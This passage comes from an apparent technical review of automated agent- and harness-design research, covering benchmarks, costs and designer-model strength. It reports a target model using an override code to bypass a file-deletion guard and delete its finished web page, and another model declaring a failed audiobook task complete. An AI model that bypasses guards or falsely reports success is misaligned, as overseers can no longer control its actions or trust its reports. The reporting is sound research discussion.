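| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

HumanEval is another set of Python exercises. The vote among five answers had the best average of the hand-made methods, and AFlow beat that average by 4.3 points. The paper calls this a 5.7% improvement because it divides the gain by the vote's average.

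The low scores for Meta Agent Search are harder to interpret. On MBPP, its agent scored 18 points lower than a single call to the same model. The search keeps an archive that includes simple hand-made designs, so it shouldn't have ended with such a poor agent unless the validation scores were misleading or the method was a bad fit for the setup. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so it is weak evidence about how well Meta Agent Search can do.

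AFlow's largest gain over the vote was on MBPP, and part of it probably comes from access to a test case. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Zhang and colleagues let workflows run the first test case of each problem, which a single call doesn't get to do. On HotpotQA, the discovered workflow asks for three answers, picks one and trims it to a bare name or phrase. The scoring compares words, so a shorter answer can score higher even if it is no more correct. Zhang and colleagues say that formatting affects these scores.

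The workflows also made cheap models competitive. GPT-4o mini with its AFlow workflow scored 94.7% on HumanEval and cost about 5 cents for the whole test set. A single call per problem to the larger GPT-4o scored 93.9% and cost 64 cents. The difference in accuracy is about one problem, so the saving is the more meaningful result. These costs exclude the search for the workflow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about 44 US dollars for its own 20-round AFlow search. Hu and colleagues estimate that a run of Meta Agent Search costs about 300 dollars for the reasoning benchmarks and 500 for ARC, including the evaluation.

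### Does it help to read earlier designs?

Meta Agent Search assumes that the designer learns from the archive. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by changing only which earlier designs the designer sees. They compared three strategies:

- **Cumulative:** the designer sees every earlier agent, as in Meta Agent Search.
- **Parallel:** it sees only the seven hand-made designs from the start, so it never learns what the search has found.
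- **Evolutionary:** it sees the seven best agents so far.

GPT-4o was again the designer and GPT-3.5 the target. Each search produced 30 agents and scored them on 128 training tasks, or on 32 tasks five times each for GPQA. El and colleagues then ran the agent with the best training score on held-out tasks. The results are averages over three searches:

| Held-out score | Best hand-made design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
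|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The designer did better when it ignored all the new agents (the parallel strategy) than when it read them all (the cumulative strategy). The cumulative strategy also produced more bad agents. On MGSM, its 15 best agents averaged 22.4% on the training tasks, compared with 39.8% for the parallel strategy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant code builds up in the prompt because the archive contains whole programs and their scores but not which change helped.

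El and colleagues conclude that showing only the best agents improves the search further. This holds for the training scores, where the evolutionary strategy averages 60.3 and the parallel one 60.0. On held-out tasks the parallel strategy is slightly ahead, and the difference is small given that there were only three searches. The evidence against showing every agent is much stronger than the evidence for showing only the best ones.

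These searches also gained less than the original experiments, although both used the same pair of models. The cumulative strategy beat the best hand-made design by 3.2 points on average, while Hu and colleagues reported gains that average 8.7 points on the same four benchmarks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different samples of questions and chose the best hand-made design in different ways.

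### How different the designs are

A search that produces 30 agents normally keeps one. The others would still be useful if each were good at a different kind of question, because the harness could then send each question to the right agent. El and colleagues tested this by listing every agent's scores on the training questions and comparing the lists. For agents $i$ and $j$ with score lists $s_i$ and $s_j$, the similarity is

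$$\cos(s_i, s_j) = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i \rVert\, \lVert s_j \rVert}.$$

If two agents each solve 60 of 100 questions, the value is 1 when they solve the same 60 and 0.6 when they have 36 in common, the overlap expected by chance.

The agents tended to succeed on the same questions, most of all under the evolutionary strategy. Agents from the cumulative strategy overlapped least, but that is not necessarily a strength, because many of them were inaccurate and agents that solve fewer questions tend to have fewer successes in common. El and colleagues saw similar trends with a second measure that also counts shared failures.

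Coverage was high, with an average of 95.9% of the questions on each benchmark solved by at least one of the 90 agents from the three parallel searches. Lucky guesses could explain the high coverage on MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple-choice. On MGSM, where the answer is a number, coverage was 95.3%, while the best single agent averaged 56.2% on the training questions. GPT-3.5 could therefore solve most of the MGSM problems with at least one of the designs. El and colleagues did not give one plain design 90 attempts, so the result doesn't show how much of the coverage came from different designs and how much from repeated attempts.

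### When a search pays for itself

The search is a fixed cost, and each later use of the agent adds a running cost. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c_d$ and $c_h$ the cost per question of the designed agent and the best hand-made one, and $p_d$ and $p_h$ their accuracies. After $n$ questions, the cost per correct answer is $(C_0 + n c_d)/(n p_d)$ for the designed agent and $c_h/p_h$ for the hand-made one. The two are equal when

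$$n = \frac{C_0}{\dfrac{p_d}{p_h}\,c_h - c_d}.$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never recovers its cost. The designed agent can therefore cost more per question, but only in proportion to its extra accuracy.

El and colleagues found that the parallel strategy breaks even at about 15,000 questions on both DROP and MMLU. On DROP, the designed agent scores 72.6 and the hand-made one 64.8. If these scores are accuracies, the designed agent gives 15,000 × 0.726 = 10,890 correct answers, and the hand-made one needs 10,890 / 0.648, or about 16,800 questions, to match it. At break-even, the search plus 15,000 runs of the designed agent therefore cost as much as about 16,800 runs of the hand-made one.

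The search alone required 30 × 128 = 3,840 runs, in addition to the designer's own work. Suppose that each of those runs cost the same as one run of the hand-made agent, and leave out the designer's work. The 15,000 runs of the designed agent must then cost no more than about 13,000 hand-made runs, which makes it 14% cheaper per question. The same assumptions show how sensitive the result is:

| Cost per question, relative to the hand-made agent | Questions needed to repay the search on DROP |
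|---|---|
| 14% cheaper | about 15,000 |
| The same | about 32,000 |
| 10% more expensive | about 190,000 |
| 12% more expensive, or worse | never |

According to El and colleagues, most searches never broke even because the designed agents usually cost more to run than the hand-made ones. On MGSM, the parallel strategy raised accuracy by a factor of 1.35 but still did not pay for itself at any scale. By the break-even formula, the winning agent must have cost at least 35% more per question. Cheaper models wouldn't necessarily change this, because halving every price leaves the break-even point unchanged.

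However, *MetaAgent* (2025) reports that automatically designed systems used fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in deployment than MetaGPT, a hand-designed system. That comparison covers only 11 tasks.

Cost per correct answer is also a narrow measure. It suits a user who can easily recognize and discard wrong answers. The bookkeeper, who needs one particular total to be right, might pay more for each answer. So might someone who wants a model to do a task it can't otherwise do reliably. Many customers can afford a search that costs between 44 and 500 dollars.

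### What newer work has changed

Several methods break the search into smaller parts. *FlowBot* (2026) has an outer loop that edits the workflow and an inner loop that improves the prompt of each call. It allows only simple chains of calls, so its search space is smaller than AFlow's. *HierFlow* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search for each one, starting from a direct attempt. *FlowScout* (2026) includes calls to outside tools in the workflow and uses records of past tasks to guide the search.

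*AgentFactory* (2026) optimizes for both accuracy and low cost, and can choose between a small open model and GPT-4o mini. *FlowBank* (2026) prepares workflows in advance and reuses them according to the question. A single workflow for a whole benchmark may suit some questions badly, but designing a new one for every question adds work each time the system answers.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that many discovered workflows don't need several agents. When every call uses the same model, one agent can carry out all the steps in a single conversation. It performs about as well and costs much less, because the system can reuse its computations on text the model has already read. This lowers $c_d$ in the break-even formula, so a search could pay for itself sooner, although hand-made workflows with several calls could save money in the same way. The study also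 found that automatically designed workflows clearly beat hand-made ones, so the benefit of the search doesn't depend on having many agents.

The designer can also change. *BayesFlow* (2026) distinguishes methods that use an existing model as the designer from those that train one, such as Weak-for-Strong, which trains a small model to design workflows for stronger ones. Hu and colleagues suggested that the designer could also improve its own code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine later implemented a version of that idea.

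In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, people decide how many rounds to run and when to score a design. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) leaves those decisions to the designer, a coding agent that is given a time limit and a scoring program and asked to build another agent for programming and command-line tasks. The more successful designers spent longer on each version and used the scoring program sparingly. The weaker ones often settled on a minimal design and stopped improving it. Many also lost track of the time and ran out before finishing.

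## How a coding agent rewrites the whole harness

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the designer writes code, but people decide what it reads. In Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, the designer is a coding agent that works in a folder of files and decides for itself what to read. The harness it writes can have its own rules for searching documents, storing notes, building prompts and deciding when a task is finished.

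### The search loop

The designer in these experiments was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Each harness is a single Python file, usually between 100 and 1,000 lines long. A search runs as follows:

1. The researchers supply a few existing harnesses. The system runs the target model under each one on a set of search tasks.
2. The system gives every harness its own directory, which holds its code, its scores and the full traces of its runs.
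3. The designer looks through these directories with ordinary commands, such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given text, and `cat`, which prints a file. It decides for itself what to open.
4. The designer writes one or more new harnesses. Each can be a small change to any earlier harness or a complete rewrite.
5. A separate program tests the new harnesses and saves the results in new directories, and the designer returns to step 3.

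GEPA and AFlow use a formula to choose a parent. Meta-Harness has no such rule, but its designer often starts from a strong earlier harness.

People still write the instructions that explain to the designer where the files are, what it may change and what to aim for. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped more than adding rounds or candidates. They recommend running several short searches just to refine the instructions before starting a full search.

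### How much the designer can read

For each method, Lee and colleagues estimated how much text one evaluation produces for the designer, using the largest experiment in each paper:

| Method | Tokens per evaluation | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 2,000 | Earlier prompts and their scores |
| GEPA | 8,000 | Feedback drawn from traces |
| TextGrad | 15,000 | Comments on the current text |
| Meta-Harness | up to 10,000,000 | All code, scores and traces |

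The designer reads only part of the 10 million tokens, which are far too many for a model to take in at once. In the search on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per round, with a range of 69 to 99. About 41% of these files were harness code and 40% were traces.

Lee and colleagues think this access matters because a decision in a harness can cause a failure many steps later. Suppose the bookkeeper's harness saves only the first sentence of each note about a supplier. Months later, a total is wrong because the harness dropped a second sentence that explained the supplier's credit notes. The score shows only that the total is wrong, and a summary might wrongly list an arithmetic error as the cause. To find the cause, the designer needs both the trace, which shows the shortened note, and the code that shortened it.

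They tested this idea by running three versions of the text-classification search described below. In all three, the designer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses.

| Additional material for the designer | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, even the median candidate beat the best candidate from either of the other versions. These scores are from the search tasks and cover only one kind of problem, so better summaries or other tasks might narrow the gap. Traces helped much less in Chen's experiment with GEPA. Code may need more diagnosis than a prompt does, but the two experiments also used different tasks and designers.

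### Text classification

In the first experiment, the target model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selected what to store from them. The model then classified new cases. The search used three datasets: LawBench, with 215 possible criminal charges; Symptom2Disease, with 22 diseases; and USPTO-50k, where the model must name the chemicals that react to form a given product. The search produced 40 candidate harnesses in 20 rounds.

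| Accuracy on held-out tasks | USPTO-50k | Symptom2Disease | LawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.0 | 63.2 | 7.0 | 27.4 |
| All examples in the prompt | 15.0 | 78.3 | 29.0 | 40.8 |
| ACE | 16.0 | 77.8 | 29.0 | 40.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 14.0 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 48.6 |

The harness beat ACE by 7.7 points on average and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. About 70% of the gain came from LawBench, and on USPTO-50k the harness did slightly worse than ACE.

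The harness writes a prompt that lists every possible label, then gives the most relevant stored example for each, and finally shows pairs of very similar cases with different labels. This design probably helps most on LawBench, where a handful of similar cases could easily leave out the correct charge. On nine datasets not used in the search, the harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% without examples.

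Lee and colleagues also gave other search methods the same designer and the same number of candidates as Meta-Harness. On the search tasks, the best candidate from Meta-Harness scored 56.7%, compared with 45.6% for TTT-Discover, 43.3% for OpenEvolve and 40.2% for GEPA. A control that produced independent variations of the starting harness, without learning from earlier results, reached 44.2%, which is higher than OpenEvolve and GEPA. The budgets match only in the number of candidates tested. Meta-Harness let its designer read far more, which uses more tokens.

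### Olympiad mathematics

The second experiment tested whether worked solutions to other problems help a model with olympiad mathematics. The harness could search a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems and put some of them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues removed problems that matched the test questions. The search for a harness ran for 40 rounds and produced 109 candidate harnesses. They chose one based on its scores with GPT-OSS-20B as the target model, then tested it with five models on 200 new problems, with three attempts per problem.

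| | Average accuracy over five models |
|---|---|
| No worked solutions | 34.1% |
| Ordinary keyword search | 37.5% |
| Search by similarity of meaning, five solutions | 38.1% |
| Meta-Harness | 38.8% |

The paper describes this as a gain of 4.7 points across five held-out models. However, GPT-OSS-20B helped to select the harness, so only four were new to it: GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. The average gain over those four is slightly higher, at about 5.1 points. Most of the gain comes from giving the models worked solutions at all. The discovered harness beat keyword search by 1.3 points and similarity search by 0.7, and differences that small could be noise. But the discovered harness improved all five models, while similarity search made two of them slightly worse.

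The harness sorts problems by their wording into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and each group has its own search rule. For combinatorics, it finds 20 candidates, removes near-duplicates, ranks the rest by relevance and difficulty, and keeps three. For geometry, it uses one hard problem and the two closest matches. The designer made this version by merging two earlier harnesses, one with a better geometry rule and the other with a better combinatorics rule.

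### Terminal-Bench 2

The third experiment started from two strong public harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. The scores for the hand-made harnesses come from the official leaderboard.

| Tasks passed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Best hand-made harness | 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 35.5% (Goose) |
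| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

Meta-Harness came second among harnesses for Opus 4.6 and first among those for Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its published code.

This is the weakest of the three results as evidence of a general improvement, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. The researchers argue that the benchmark is too small to split and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it. They checked the new harness for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can't rule out that the harness did well on these 89 by chance. Its lead over Terminus-KIRA on Opus 4.6 is about one and a half tasks. The experiment also doesn't show whether simple retries would have gained as much, which later studies tested.

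### Seven rounds of edits

The log from the Terminal-Bench 2 search shows how the designer arrived at its main change. Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4% in this run, lower than its leaderboard score.

In round 1, the designer removed stray markers from the terminal output and added code to stop the model from looping. It also rewrote the prompt to tell the model to clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9%. In round 2, the designer kept the new prompt and removed a step that made the model confirm twice that it had finished. The score fell again, to 57.8%.

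In round 3, the designer noted that both failures used the new prompt. It concluded that the cleanup instruction was making the model delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the fixes from round 1 and scored 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the prompt or the control code also scored below the starting harness.

In round 7, the coding agent left all the existing code alone and added about 80 lines that run before the model's first turn. They collect a description of the machine, including the files in the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, and add it to the prompt. Without this description, the model typically spent its first two to four turns finding this out. This version became the best candidate of the run. The final harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, which tended to need specialist software such as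 chess engines or biology libraries.

Lee and colleagues see this as evidence that the designer can work out why a change failed. The comparison in round 3 was a sensible test, and the recovery of more than four points fits the diagnosis. But the remaining difference of about one point amounts to roughly one task, and the designer's explanations are model output that nobody tested separately.

### Where the sixfold claim comes from

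Lee and colleagues begin their paper by stating that a change of harness can produce a sixfold difference in performance with the same model. Their source is a test of coding agents by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Mobile*. It has 50 tasks from the iOS app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Each task asks the agent to add a feature to a very large body of code. The researchers ran several models in four ready-made coding products, which solved the following numbers of tasks:

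| Tasks solved out of 50 | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| GLM-4.6 | not tested | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 0 | not tested | 3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved six tasks in Cursor and one in OpenCode, which is the sixfold difference. One more success in OpenCode would have halved the ratio, and a change of one task between runs is normal. In Claude Code, three runs of Opus 4.5 solved three, four and three tasks. The share of individual checks passed is a steadier measure. Opus 4.5 passed 28.1% in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode, a factor of 2.3. The checks inspect only the text of the code changes, without running the app.

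The ratio also differs for other models. It is 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.5 for GLM-4.6. GPT-5.1 did best in OpenCode, the product where Opus 4.5 did worst. People designed all four products, so the comparison doesn't show how much an automated search can add.

The Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard is better evidence that the choice of harness matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.9% of tasks in the OpenHands harness and 35.5% in Goose, or 2.6 times as many. That is the difference between a poor harness and a good one, so someone who already has a good harness should expect a smaller gain. With Haiku 4.5, for example, Meta-Harness scored 1.1 times as high as Terminus-KIRA.

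### Edits that come with predictions

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, also have a coding agent edit the whole harness, but they require it to predict the effect of each change. Their harness keeps seven kinds of component in separate files:

- the system prompt
- tool descriptions
- the tools' code
- middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps
- skills, which are instructions the model loads when it needs them
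- sub-agents
- long-term memory

A debugging agent first reads the traces and writes a report on each task. The designer works mainly from these reports but can check the original traces. For each edit, the designer records the failure that prompted it, the likely cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. The system tests these predictions in the next round and reverses edits that didn't work.

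GPT-5.4 was the target model, the debugger and the designer. The starting harness had only one tool, for running shell commands. Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, the share of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks passed rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's hand-made Codex passed 71.9%. Here too the search used all 89 test tasks. The 77.0% matches the best round of the search, with two attempts per task, so it probably overstates the gain.

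The researchers then tested the finished harness, without further changes, on new models and a different benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it scored 75.6% with GPT-5.4, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, and used 12% fewer tokens. The harness helped new models on the tasks it was developed on, but there is little evidence that it solves more tasks of other kinds.

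The designer was much better at predicting repairs than damage. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix started passing, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate for random predictions. Lin and colleagues also added each evolved part to the starting harness on its own. The harness scored 75.3% with the evolved memory, 73.0% with the tools and 71.9% with the middleware, but 67.4% with the new system prompt, which was lower than the starting harness scored.

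Code can block an action that advice in the prompt fails to prevent. In one task that required an image file, the target model drew the correct image, checked it and then deleted it while tidying up, even though the prompt already advised against destroying finished work. In round 5, the designer added a guard to the tool that runs commands. After a successful final check, the guard records which files the check used and blocks any command that would delete them, unless the model adds an override code. The model went from failing both attempts to passing both.

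In another task, the model set up a working web page, then used the override code to delete it and leave things clean for grading. The designer changed the guard to refuse such deletions outright, and both attempts passed in round 8.

### Tuning settings instead of code

*HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) searches over a harness's settings without changing its code. Engineers write the optional features, and the search selects which to switch on and where to set their thresholds. The harness has about 40 settings, so even if each had only two values, there would be about a trillion combinations.

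Like MIPRO, HARBOR uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which combinations to try next, an approach called Bayesian optimization. The budget allowed at most about ten full runs of Terminal-Bench 2 per week, so HARBOR can also test a combination on 8, 22 or 44 tasks. For each combination $c$, the statistical model gives a predicted pass rate $\mu(c)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(c)$. HARBOR tests only combinations that satisfy

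$$\mu(c) - z\,\sigma(c) \ge R_0 - \delta,$$

where $R_0$ is the pass rate with every optional feature off, $\delta$ is the loss that the engineers will tolerate, and $z$ sets how cautious the search is. A combination with a good prediction can still fail this test if the prediction is very uncertain.

The case for such a search comes from four rounds of manual tuning with GPT-5.4 nano. The harness passed 15 of 89 tasks with all the extra features off and 17 with five of them on. It passed 13 after the engineers added a step where the model reviews its own answer, and 12 after they replaced that step with three published techniques. Chance alone can move each total by three or four tasks, so the totals are weak evidence on their own.

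In the logs, most of the review step's revisions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although other developers had reported that a similar step helped a stronger model. A feature that shortened long outputs also saved the shortened versions for later use, so the model lost details it needed. Two other features had no effect because of programming mistakes the engineers hadn't noticed.

HARBOR could switch off the review step, and it automatically drops features that never become active. It needs no designer model for this, but it can't fix the programming mistakes or add a feature nobody has written.

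## How much the designer model's own ability matters

In most of the searches described so far, the designer was stronger than the target. GPT-4o designed agents for GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed workflows for GPT-4o mini. These results don't show whether the gains depend on a strong designer. An early result from GEPA suggested they might not, since prompts developed entirely with the small Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini. Later studies varied the designer on purpose, and the results of two of the largest seem to conflict.

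### Seven designers, three targets

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, distinguish the ability to write a useful change to a harness from the ability to make use of such a change. They are not the team behind *Agentic Harness Engineering*. To measure the ability to write changes, they kept the targets fixed and swapped the designers. The seven designers ranged from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to Claude Opus 4.6. The targets were Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3-235B.

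They used the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each take three to six calls to outside tools, chosen from a set of 220. SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields, such as data analysis and audio.

The target attempts a batch of tasks under the current harness. The designer then reads the traces, scores and feedback from that batch and edits the harness for the next one. Each task counts only once, under the harness in place at the time, so a task's score never benefits from lessons about that same task. The designer can edit only the target's skill files, except on MCP-Atlas, where it can also change the system prompt and add notes to the memory. It cannot change the tools or the control code.

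| Designer | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +7.4 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8.0 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +8.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +5.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.8 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

The figures are average gains over the three targets, in percentage points. The best and worst designers are at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark, and each benchmark has a different best designer. Averaged over all three benchmarks, the targets gained 4.4 points with Opus 4.6 as the designer and 3.9 with Qwen3.5-9B.

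Qwen3-32B solves only 3.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks itself, but as a designer it raised Qwen3-235B from 20.7% to 39.8% and Opus 4.6 from 74.2% to 76.2%. With Opus 4.6 as the designer, the same two targets reached 38.0% and 76.4%. A model can therefore write useful instructions for tasks that it almost never solves. This is probably because the designer reads what the target tried and how the verifier scored it.

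For one SkillsBench task, which involves processing a log of computing jobs, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill with the same five steps. Without a skill, Opus 4.6 left out a step that filters for finished jobs and scored 0.67. Both skills included that step, and Opus 4.6 scored 1.0 with either.

The study is better evidence that weak designers can help than that all designers are equal. A single score on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the study could miss real differences of that size. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B led Opus 4.6 by four solved tasks out of 258. The same small model was the best designer on that benchmark for Sonnet 4.6 but the worst for Opus 4.6.

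Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified also came from one target. Qwen3-235B improved by 14 to 19 points whichever model designed for it, while the two Claude targets improved by less than 4. Perhaps almost any sensible instructions would have helped Qwen3-235B. This remains possible because the experiment didn't include a generic, hand-written skill for comparison.

### Which targets can use the help

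Lin and colleagues then measured the second ability with six targets and three designers. For each target, they report the largest gain that any of the three designers produced:

| Target | Before, SWE-bench Verified | Before, MCP-Atlas | Before, SkillsBench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Gain, MCP-Atlas | Gain, SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | +4.4 | +1.0 | +5.8 |
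| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 25.0% | 4.7% | +19.3 | +4.3 | +1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 28.0% | 0.0% | +15.8 | +7.0 | +7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 42.4% | 5.8% | +2.4 | +3.6 | +15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 54.0% | 24.4% | +2.8 | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 61.0% | 25.6% | +2.6 | +3.6 | +5.8 |

Reporting the best of three slightly inflates every target model's score. For instance, with Opus 4.6 as the designer, Haiku 4.5 fell from 66.0% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

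Mid-strength target models gained the most on the two large benchmarks. The strongest models already solved most of the SWE-bench tasks, so they had less to gain. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but gained little relative to that room. It gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than any Claude model, but this removed only about 5% of its failures, compared with 10% for Opus 4.6 and 24% for Qwen3-235B.

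SkillsBench fits this pattern less well, because Qwen3-32B gained more there than Qwen3-235B, although by only four tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also cites an experiment in which the weakest target gained most, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks and kinds of edit.

In the SkillsBench traces, Lin and colleagues found that one cause of the weak model's low gains is that weak models often don't load the skills. Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its attempts and GPT-OSS-120B in 45%, compared with 96% for the two strongest Claude models. In one task, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the loading request in the same message as its analysis and plan. The harness only accepts a loading request sent on its own, so the model never received the skill's instructions.

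The other cause is that weak models don't follow the skills they load. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge with the models' names hidden, found that Qwen3-32B followed the loaded skill in 14% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 76%. The judge also scored how closely each model kept to the instructions, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In a task that required an audiobook, the skill listed other speech programs to try if the first failed. Qwen3-32B's first attempt ended in an error, but it never tried the alternatives and eventually declared the task complete.

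Loading a skill doesn't ensure that a model will follow it or complete the task. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them only 35% of the time. It passed just 2% of the SkillsBench attempts in which it had loaded a skill.

The loading failure is partly a fault of the harness. A few lines of code could make it accept the longer message or paste the relevant skill into the prompt automatically. The designers in this experiment couldn't make either change because they weren't allowed to edit code.

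The new skills also left most of the performance gap between target models. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B reached 40.0% with its best designer, while Opus 4.6 scored 75.2% with its worst.

### Five designers with a whole codebase to edit

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave designers much more freedom. The designer starts with a simple working harness and may change almost any of its files. The designer also decides which tasks to run, within a budget of four passes through the development tasks and four through the validation tasks. It can read traces from the development tasks but sees only an average score for the validation tasks. At the end, it submits one version, which a separate server runs three times on held-out tasks.

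There were three target models across the four benchmarks: DeepSeek V4 Flash for OfficeQA (questions about a collection of documents) and BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of texts), Grok Build for Terminal-Bench 2, and GPT-5.4 mini for GAIA (questions that take several steps and tools). Each of the five designer models worked both in OpenCode, a coding harness all five shared, and in a harness from its own developer, such as Claude Code or Codex. With some additional experiments, this made 111 scored runs.

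The benchmarks start from different scores, so Ursekar and colleagues compare designers by *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a designer achieves. If $J_0$ is the held-out score of the starting harness and $J_1$ the score of the submitted one, both between 0 and 1, then

$$g = \frac{J_1 - J_0}{1 - J_0}.$$

A normalized gain of 1 means that the new harness solves everything, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the designer lowered the score. On OfficeQA, the starting harness scored 0.341, which left 0.659 to gain. Claude Opus 5, working in OpenCode, had a normalized gain of 0.63, which raised the score by 0.63 × 0.659 = 0.415, to about 0.756. GPT-5.6 Terra, also in OpenCode, had a normalized gain of 0.14, which raised the score to about 0.433.

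| Normalized gain, designer in OpenCode | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Smallest difference treated as real | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.035 |

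GAIA is a special case because its starting harness doesn't work at all, so the designer has to build a harness instead of improving one. The normalized gain on GAIA is therefore the final score.

Opus 5 is clearly ahead and Terra clearly behind. The three models between them are too close to rank, because each combination was run only twice and the two runs sometimes differed a lot. For example, Kimi K3's two OfficeQA runs in OpenCode gained 0.23 and 0.59.

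Changing the designer model moved the normalized gain by 0.142 on average, and changing the coding harness the designer ran in moved it by 0.079. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the designer, for example, the gain on OfficeQA was 0.29 in OpenCode and 0.49 in Codex. A weak result can therefore be partly due to the designer's harness.

Ursekar and colleagues also tested successive releases from two companies as designers on OfficeQA, with the same target, starting harness and budget. Over five GPT releases, the normalized gain rose with each release, from 0.03 to 0.49, which corresponds to a rise in the final score from about 36% to 66%. Five Claude Opus releases had gains between 0.37 and 0.59, but newer releases didn't always do better. Because both series cover only one benchmark, they show that designers can improve a great deal between releases, but not that they do so on every benchmark.

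The starting harnesses were deliberately basic, which makes the gains look larger than an expert would get. The researchers also ran the same target models in several ready-made public harnesses. The best of these scored 73.4% on OfficeQA, compared with 75.6% for Opus 5's design, and 70.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 72.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a ready-made harness passed 60.7% of tasks, while the best design passed 46%. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how close a designer can bring a poor harness to the performance of good existing ones.

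Designers that tried more kinds of change tended to produce larger gains on all four benchmarks. Ursekar and colleagues listed eight kinds, including changes to the prompt, step limit, tools and error handling. Opus 5 tried all eight in every OfficeQA run, while Terra in OpenCode tried fewer than half on average. Designers that tried more kinds also changed more code overall, so the variety of changes may not have caused the larger gains.

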